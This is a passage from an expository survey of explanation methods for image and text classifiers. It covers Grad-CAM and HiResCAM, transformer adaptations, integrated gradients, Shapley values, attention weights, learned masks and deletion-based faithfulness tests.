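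HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because Draelos and Carin defined the locations the model uses as the terms that HiResCAM computes. The experiment therefore can't confirm that HiResCAM is faithful, and only the proof supports that. The distances for Grad-CAM are informative because they show that gradients in trained networks vary enough across a feature map for averaging to change the result.

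They then asked online workers to compare the two maps for 250 pairs of image and class from the ResNet-34 variant. Five workers answered three questions about each pair. The workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight smoother or rounder more often than the HiResCAM highlight for all 20 classes, larger for 16 and more focused on the named object for 18. For dogs, 71% of the answers called the Grad-CAM highlight larger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM highlight larger and 68% the HiResCAM highlight.

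Grad-CAM also did slightly better when Draelos and Carin turned the maps into object masks. Its mean intersection over union was 29.4 against 28.9 on DenseNet, and 31.8 against 29.1 on ResNet, so its maps were more plausible for these networks even though they were less faithful. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the model used, which happens to cover more of the object.

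A classifier may recognise a train by its tracks, so they reject judging an explanation by how well it overlaps the object. They also claim that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. This is too strong, because one can also test the method on a model built so that the regions it uses are known in advance, as later researchers did.

In medicine, a smooth but wrong map could mislead someone about whether a model is safe to use. Draelos and Carin show two examples from a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. Both abnormalities were in the lungs, which the HiResCAM maps highlighted. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall instead, as if the network had used the wrong part of the scan. We can't tell from two chosen examples how often this happens.

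### A network that cannot see part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Any highlight in that part is an error, whether or not one accepts HiResCAM's definition of a contribution.

They first proved a result about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each small window, and one linear layer. All weights have random initial values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, except that the weights connecting the lower half of the feature maps to the output are zero. Let $V$ be the number of filters, $h \times w$ the size of the feature maps before pooling and $h' \times w'$ their size afterwards. If $m$ is the patch of the image behind position $(i,j)$, the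 expected Grad-CAM value there satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(i,j)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

With more than 20 filters, the right-hand side is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches that the network cannot see. The reason is fairly simple. The weight that Grad-CAM gives to a feature map is an average over the visible and the invisible half, so it is usually not zero. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the weighted sum of activations at an invisible position. ReLU then removes the negative outcomes, which leaves a positive average. (The threshold of 20 comes from a simplifying step in the proof. The exact expectation is positive for any number of filters.)

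The theorem concerns an untrained network, so it doesn't measure how large the error is in practice. It does show that Grad-CAM's formula doesn't distinguish positions the network uses from positions that are merely active.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 and trained it on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers set every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer to zero and kept it there during training. The receptive fields of the top five rows extend into the lower part of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network was still a realistic classifier, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, against 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

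They then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same class, one of them in the invisible strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit. An animal in the strip activates the filters for its class, so these images are a hard test for any method that relies on activations.

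The score is the Euclidean norm of the heatmap inside the strip divided by the norm of the entire heatmap, times 100. A correct map scores 0, and a map of uniform brightness would score about 49.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
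| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | score when the map is used to mask the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in score when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | weights chosen to maximise the masked image's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern across the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

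Every method with one weight per feature map highlighted the invisible animal to some extent. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only a little better than Grad-CAM, even though they rerun the network with changed inputs or activations instead of using gradients. This suggests that the single weight per map causes the problem, rather than the gradients.

Grad-CAM's error is moderate. A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared intensity lies in the strip, although the figure varied widely between images. The network is an extreme case, because an ordinary classifier makes some use of every position. The experiment proves that Grad-CAM can highlight regions with no influence, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical heatmap is wrong. Grad-CAM had earlier passed a well-known test with randomised weights, so passing that test doesn't rule out this kind of error.

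HiResCAM scores 0 because the gradient is exactly zero in the bottom nine rows of the feature maps. It does so even though its guarantee doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. When the map is enlarged, those nine rows cover most of the image, and HiResCAM leaves 61% of it blank although only 24% is invisible to the network. The other blank pixels can affect the prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat the missing colour as a separate problem, and their score doesn't penalise it, since a map confined to the top row of pixels would also get 0. A blank area in a HiResCAM map is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored the pixels there.

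### Vision transformers have no feature maps

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. ViT-B/16, a standard model, usually takes an image of 224×224 pixels and makes 196 tokens from patches of 16×16 pixels. It also adds a classification token, whose final vector goes to the classifier. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to mix information between the tokens. No layer produces a grid of activations from a convolutional filter, so applying Grad-CAM's formula requires choosing a substitute for those activations.

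Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out the choices that an adaptation has to make:

- Which representation takes the place of the feature maps. Each layer offers at least six, including the token vectors before attention, the attention weights, the output of each head, and the output of the feedforward network that follows attention. One also has to pick the layer.
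- Which output to differentiate. It may be a class score or a probability, or for a model that reads both images and text, a score for how well a caption matches a picture.
- How to combine tokens and heads. The weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the classification token alone, and one can merge the heads before or after applying ReLU.
- How to rebuild the grid. The usual way is to drop the classification token and lay out the other values in the order of the patches. This assumes that each token still stands for its own patch, although attention has mixed in information from the rest of the image.

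Published adaptations make these choices in incompatible ways. Wall and colleagues describe a method for video that averages gradients over tokens, which gives one weight per dimension of the token vectors and stays close to the original Grad-CAM. A lung nodule classifier instead averages over the dimensions, which gives one weight per token. A system that answers questions about pictures multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, where that gradient is positive, and adds up the results. Because it doesn't average gradients, this method resembles HiResCAM more than Grad-CAM, even though it is called Grad-CAM.

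If the classifier reads only the classification token, the patch tokens output by the last layer cannot affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map that averages those gradients is blank. One widely cited method avoids this by using the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to the patches. According to Wall and colleagues, its inventors presented this as the best way they had found and gave little formal justification.

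To see how much the choices matter, Wall and colleagues computed maps for one photograph of a wheaten terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Twelve layers, six representations and two ways of weighting alone make 144 combinations. Some of the maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. A researcher who tries several settings and prints the most convincing map can make the model look sensible without intending to deceive anyone, and a reader who is told only that the map comes from Grad-CAM cannot tell that it was selected this way.

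### An audit of 175 papers

Wall and colleagues also checked how researchers report their methods. In April 2026, they searched only three publicly accessible sources of computer vision and machine learning papers and found more than 550 candidates published since 2021. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer or a model based on one. They read all 175 and sorted them by the support each gave for its method.

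| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justified the adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis | 26 | 15% |
| Cited relevant work without stating that they used its method | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing | 13 | 7% |

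Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each defined a distinct adaptation, and the other 13 reused one of these. Even among the papers that defined one, several left out details such as the exact representation or the treatment of the classification token. So for most of the 175 papers, a reader couldn't reconstruct the heatmap from the text and its references. In 135 of them, the heatmaps served only as illustrations. In another 23, they were part of the method, for instance to produce a first outline of an object, so an unclear procedure could also affect the results.

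The audit examines reporting and does not measure faithfulness, as Wall and colleagues state. An adaptation may produce misleading maps even when it is fully described, and a paper that cites only the original method may have used a good adaptation. Some researchers may also have published code that contains every detail missing from their papers. The shares are only approximate for the field as a whole, because the sample leaves out most journals and conferences and sorting the papers took some judgement.

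*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of a small vision transformer and measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which removes the most highlighted parts first. Lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random ranking at 0.480. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information flows through the model, scored 0.221. This is limited evidence against Grad-CAM on transformers, because it comes from one industrial dataset and from the layer where gradients at the patch tokens are most likely to vanish. Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on the convolutional networks in the same study, so its poor score on the transformer may not be due to the architecture.

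Attention rollout isn't a safe replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that it lacks a theoretical justification, and because it uses only attention weights, it gives the same map for every class. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), rollout did worse than AGCAM, a transformer method related to Grad-CAM that combines gradients with attention. The test compared removing the least important patches first with removing the most important first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269 and AGCAM 0.369 (higher is better).

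*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. CAM-family methods had limited robustness on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other, while rollout was stable but located objects poorly. A good result for Grad-CAM on a ResNet is therefore little reason to trust it on a transformer, and a result for one adaptation of Grad-CAM may not hold for another with the same name.

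## Scoring input features directly and turning scores into masks

Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature maps, which transformers do not have. Other methods score the pixels or tokens directly, and researchers who explain models of source code mostly use these methods. The table compares five of them for a 200-token program.

| Method | Score of a token | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | rate at which the class score changes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | zero where the function is flat |
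| Occlusion | drop in the class score when a neutral value replaces the token | 201 forward passes | misses parts that can stand in for each other |
| Integrated gradients | average gradient on the way from a baseline, times the distance | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | depends on the baseline |
| Shapley value | average effect of adding the token | $2^{200}$ forward passes, or about 200 per sampled order | depends on what "absent" means |
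| Attention weight | share of the token's vector in a weighted sum | 1 forward pass | ignores other routes of influence |

### Gradients and occlusion

The plain gradient method scores feature $x_i$ by $\partial f/\partial x_i$, where $f$ is the class score. For a token, this gives one number for each coordinate of its embedding. To get a single score per token, one can take either the length of the gradient vector or its dot product with the embedding. The two methods can rank tokens differently.

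The gradient is zero where the function is flat, as with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ earlier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Functions that flatten gradually have nearly the same problem. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034.

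Occlusion replaces a feature with a baseline value $x'_i$ and measures the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x'_i \text{ in place of } x_i).$$

In the first example this gives $f(2) - f(0) = 1$, so the flat region is not a problem. But both features of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) get a score of 0, since either one alone keeps the output at 1. Removing parts in pairs would reveal their joint effect, but a program of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, and this would still miss cases where any one of three parts is enough.

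### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also starts from a baseline $x'$, but changes all features together, in small steps, until they reach the input $x$. It averages the gradient along this straight line and multiplies it by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

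Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. In this example, five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give an average gradient of 2/5 and a score of 0.8. A single point at the end of the line gives a score of 0, the same as gradient times input. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

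The same paper applied the method to a model that reads a question and predicts the type of answer, such as a number or a date. Most of the highlighted words were sensible, such as "how many" for a number. The highlights also suggested that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The sensible words mainly show that the highlights are plausible. The "charles" highlight is useful because a developer can test it by swapping the name and seeing whether the prediction changes.

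### Completeness and the choice of baseline

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. To prove it, let $g(t) = f(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output at point $t$ on the line from $x'$ to $x$. By the chain rule, $g'(t)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient with respect to $x_i$ at that point. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the integral of $g'$, which is $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. This also provides a check on the calculation, because if the computed scores do not add up to this difference, the sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

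With one feature, completeness determines the score, so every complete method gives 1 in the example above. With several features, it determines only the total. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the straight-line path gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before changing $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0, because the output stays at 0 while $x_2$ is 0, and gives $x_2$ a score of 1. Raising $x_2$ first swaps these scores. All three attributions are complete. An attribution that assigned the entire 1 to a third feature, which the function ignores, would also be complete, so completeness can't establish that an attribution is faithful.

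Further axioms rule out some of these cases. One requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores, and another requires equal scores for features that have interchangeable roles and equal values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats such interchangeable features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the result with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a certain class of methods. These proofs make the method less arbitrary, but they support its scores only if one accepts the axioms. One also can't simply add axioms until only a faithful method remains, because an impossibility theorem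 cited by Sarpong and Commey rules out some attractive combinations.

The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the path. If the baseline for $x_1x_2$ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the scores change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), because only $x_2$ differs between baseline and input. Both results are correct. The first splits the credit for having both features rather than neither, and the second gives $x_2$ all the credit for being added when $x_1$ is already present.

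For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a black baseline because a black image contains no objects and the network's output for it is near zero. But black pixels then always get an attribution score of zero, even if a classifier recognises a black cat by its fur. Sarpong and Commey consider the black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could flip the sign of most features' scores. Expected gradients instead averages the result over many baselines from the training data, which avoids picking one image but makes the score a comparison with the whole dataset.

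For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros. No word has this embedding, so it isn't a valid input. The argument for using it is that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero can represent a word with no importance. It's less clear that this holds for code, where a bracket may carry little information by itself but still determine which statements belong to a loop.

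### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is its average effect when features arrive in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. Occlusion uses only one of these terms, the one in which every other feature is already present. Shapley values use all of them, so they also give credit to parts that can stand in for each other. They satisfy completeness too, with $v(\emptyset)$ as the starting point.

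Computing the exact sum requires the model's output for $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, one of several shortcuts in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP family of methods, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs. It weights the subsets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every subset. With a limited sample, the scores have random error, so they can change from one run to the next.

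The formula doesn't specify what the model receives in place of an absent feature. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanations for language models, lists this as an unsolved difficulty of SHAP, along with the amount of computation SHAP requires. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main ways to fill in absent features. The interventional version takes values from a reference distribution, ignoring the features still present. The conditional version uses values that are likely given those features.

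Interventional and conditional scores can differ even for a simple model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, each is 0 or 1 equally often, and the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional scores are 0.25 for each, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between the model's output and its average output. The conditional scores here would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, because they give half the credit to $x_2$.

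The interventional version has a different problem. It runs the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0). Someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can exploit this. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look harmless.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, how a method alters inputs, and the quantity that some methods conserve as they pass scores back through the network. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share these choices. This rule is helpful, but agreement between methods isn't strong evidence about the model either.

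In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a film-review sentiment task. The three methods agreed with each other at rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature and measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The scores correlated with the size of this effect at only 0.20 to 0.28. Some of this gap may arise because the scores explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured the language model's own output. The features were also internal activations rather than tokens. Even so, the three methods share enough assumptions that they can agree with each other and still be wrong.

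### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are tempting as explanations because the model has already computed them. The main dispute about them concerned LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and produce a vector $h_i$ for each word. An attention module gives each vector a relevance number $e_i$, and the classifier reads the weighted sum

$$c = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}.$$

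The weight $a_i$ is the share of $h_i$ in that sum. But $h_i$ also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on "film" may pass on information that came from "terrible".

Jain and Wallace made the best-known case against using attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Wiegreffe and Pinter summarised their results and replied to them in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word, while these two measures correlated well with each other. They also replaced the attention weights in trained models for each text, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the original ones. The predictions often stayed almost the same. They argued that if very different weights give the same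 prediction, the original weights cannot be a faithful explanation of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the replacement experiment. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model combines them into a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

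In the first of their own tests, they forced the model to weight all words equally. On a collection of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does almost as well without them. The score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706, when the task was to recognise diabetes from hospital records.

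In another test, they trained a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, using fixed attention weights from other sources, including the LSTM. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. The "adversarial" weights in the table come from a second LSTM, trained to make predictions similar to the first one's while keeping its attention as different as possible.

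| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, and the adversarial weights were much worse on three of them. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary and tend to mark informative words. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be informative about the correct answer without being the reason for the LSTM's prediction. The replacement experiment doesn't prove that they are unfaithful either, since a model can depend on a word even if other weights would have led to the same output.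 But both sides accept that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out words, which is a reason not to use raw attention weights as scores.

Later work mostly combined attention with other signals, such as gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients predicted this better than the weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) relayed what seems a hard question from Bastings and Filippova: why try to make attention faithful when methods designed for scoring inputs already exist?

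People continue to use attention for this purpose. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the most heavily weighted sentences of a legal case as an explanation. It also removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes, which is more informative than the weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports on a language model instructed not to produce a certain target. Average attention to the target's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so these averages could not distinguish the two outcomes. Sarpong and Commey regard the dispute as unsettled and attention as at best a partial attribution.

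### From scores to a mask

The simplest way to get a mask is to keep every part whose score exceeds a threshold. Another is to keep the $k$ parts with the highest scores. Different rules can give different masks, and the scores don't determine which mask is right. Suppose five statements of a program have scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.30. A threshold at half the maximum keeps the first two, and a top-3 cut keeps the first three. If the software takes absolute values before the top-3 cut, the mask contains the fifth statement instead of the third, although the fifth counted against the prediction.

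A threshold lets the size of the mask vary, but someone has to choose the level, and a level set relative to the maximum score always marks something, even if all the scores are tiny. A top-$k$ cut makes masks comparable in size, but it marks $k$ tokens whether one token or fifty decided the prediction. For code, the unit also matters, because adding up token scores within a statement favours long statements, while averaging favours short ones. Sarpong and Commey therefore include the grouping of features, the treatment of signs and any threshold in their checklist of what a study should report.

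A mask made from scores may also fail as an explanation even if every score is correct. For example, the function $f = 2\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.8x_3$ outputs 2.8 at (1, 1, 1). With a baseline of zero, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give the features scores of 1, 1 and 0.8. A mask that keeps the top two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, produces only 2, because $x_2$ adds nothing when $x_1$ is already present. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ would produce the full 2.8. Each score describes a single feature, so the scores can't show which features belong together in a sufficient subset. Methods that search for such subsets of a program have to test combinations directly.

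### Training a network to output the mask

Another approach is to search for the mask directly, for example by looking for a small, smooth region whose removal lowers the class score as much as possible. This requires running the model many times for each image. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network, the Explainer, to produce masks for a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

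The Explainer reads an image and outputs one mask per class, with a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for each pixel. During training, the masks of all classes present in the image form a target mask $m$, which takes the highest value at each pixel. The masks of the other classes form a non-target mask $n$ in the same way. The training loss is

$$L = L_c + \lambda_e L_e + \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv}.$$

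- $L_c$ is the classifier's error on the image multiplied by $m$. It is low if the kept part is enough for a correct classification.
- $L_e$ is the negative entropy of the classifier's output on the image multiplied by $1 - m$. It is low if the classifier can't tell from the removed part which class is right.
- $L_a$ penalises the area of both masks, and also penalises any mask of a present class that falls outside a chosen range of sizes. Without it, a mask that keeps the whole image would do very well on the first two terms.
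- $L_{tv}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the masks, which favours smooth shapes.

The first two terms closely resemble sufficiency and necessity. But $L_c$ compares the classifier's output with the true labels rather than with its original prediction, so the Explainer learns which pixels would make the classifier right. Stalder and colleagues defend this for classifiers that make few errors on the training data, and say it helps with objects the classifier misses. But when a prediction is wrong, a user wants to know what in the image caused it. They concede that the Explainer may sometimes have learned to detect objects better than the classifier. They also show an image without a bottle in which the classifier gave "bottle" a probability above 60% and the Explainer marked a region for it, so the masks reflect at least some of the classifier's mistakes.

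To test whether the masks are specific to a class, the researchers applied them to photographs and ran VGG-16 on the results. For photographs with a dog, the average probability of "dog" was 58.0% without a mask, 57.6% with the Explainer's dog mask and 41.9% with Grad-CAM's. With the Explainer's cat mask, it fell to 5.9%. The Explainer's masks preserved more of the probability than Grad-CAM's for four of the five classes tested, with "bottle" as the exception. The test favours the Explainer, which was trained on almost the same objective with a similar classifier input, while Grad-CAM was not.

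Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with outlines that people drew around the objects. The table also includes two trivial masks from their results, one that marks the whole image and one that marks nothing. Higher values are better.

| Photographs and classifier | Overlap (IoU): Explainer | Grad-CAM | Whole image | Pixel accuracy: Explainer | Grad-CAM | Nothing marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
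| VOC-2007, VGG-16 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 74.6 | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| VOC-2007, ResNet-50 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| COCO-2014, VGG-16 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| COCO-2014, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 29.6 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

The Explainer overlapped with the objects better than Grad-CAM in every row, but in the last row both trivial masks beat it on their respective measures. These numbers reflect only plausibility. In one photograph of a train, for example, the Explainer also marked the tracks, which the classifier may well have used.

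The Explainer's clearest advantage is speed. It took 8 seconds to process 210 images with VGG-16, compared with 11 seconds for Grad-CAM and almost six hours for a method that searches for each mask separately. However, training the Explainer took up to 12 hours on VOC-2007 and up to two days on COCO-2014, and a new Explainer must be trained for each new classifier.

A learned mask only partly removes the need for a hand-picked threshold. The Explainer's values are continuous, and Stalder and colleagues averaged the class test over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The weights $\lambda$ and the allowed sizes also affect how much the mask covers, much as a threshold does, but they are harder for a reader to see. Removed pixels become black, although the classifier never trained on such images and gives fairly high scores to all classes for an entirely black one. The mask is also the prediction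 of another neural network, which can make its own errors.

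## Testing highlights by removing what they mark

If a prediction depends on the parts of an input that a highlight marks, removing those parts should change the prediction more than removing others. The most popular tests of faithfulness use this idea. They need no human annotations, so a heatmap that marks the road behind a car can score well if the classifier recognises cars by the road. But the model's output may change because an input with pieces missing looks strange, rather than because evidence is gone.

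### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised two tests of this kind for images. The deletion test sets pixels to zero in the order of their heatmap values, highest first, and runs the classifier again after each step. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the originally predicted class after $i$ of $n$ steps. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities:

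$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1} + p_i}{2}.$$

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test, where a high score is good, starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order.

Suppose a heatmap ranks the four patches of a photograph in the order dog's face, dog's body, ball, grass. The table gives invented probabilities of "dog", with every removed patch replaced by black.

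| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, face first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, grass first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, face first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

The first area is $(0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1)/4 = 0.30$. The third row is the second row in reverse, because restoring the face first produces the same images as removing it last. Insertion therefore tests whether the top-ranked parts can produce the prediction without the rest, while deletion tests whether the prediction remains without them.

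*RISE* uses different replacements in its two tests. The insertion test restores regions onto a blurred canvas because the classifier might mistake an oval region on a blank canvas for a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem by leaving fewer sharp edges. The deletion test does not use blurring, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The RISE paper also introduces a highlighting method of the same name, which runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion with a sliding square. Its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion. RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because its masks also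 darken pixels towards zero.

Insertion and deletion scores can't be used to compare networks. Grad-CAM's insertion score was better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 (0.677 against 0.615), but its deletion score was worse (0.123 against 0.109). A network that gives higher probabilities throughout will tend to show this pattern even if the heatmaps are equally good.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps that pick out a few decisive regions score better on the deletion test, while more spread-out heatmaps that include secondary evidence score better on the insertion test. When the heatmaps in that paper became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

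Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect a heatmap that ranks two regions correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe a measure called fidelity that does use the sizes of the scores $\phi_i$. It takes many subsets $S$ of the input, usually of one fixed size, and computes the correlation

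$$\text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})\Big).$$

This measure still needs a replacement value, so it has the same weakness as deletion when the damaged images are unfamiliar to the model.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the corresponding tests apply to a mask. Let $r$ be the marked words, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $f$ the model's probability for its original prediction. ERASER, the collection of annotated language datasets mentioned earlier, uses two measures:

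$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the marked words lowers the probability. Low sufficiency is also good, since a value near zero means the marked words alone produce almost the full probability. If a method gives scores rather than a mask, one can mark different percentages of the top-scoring words and average the results.

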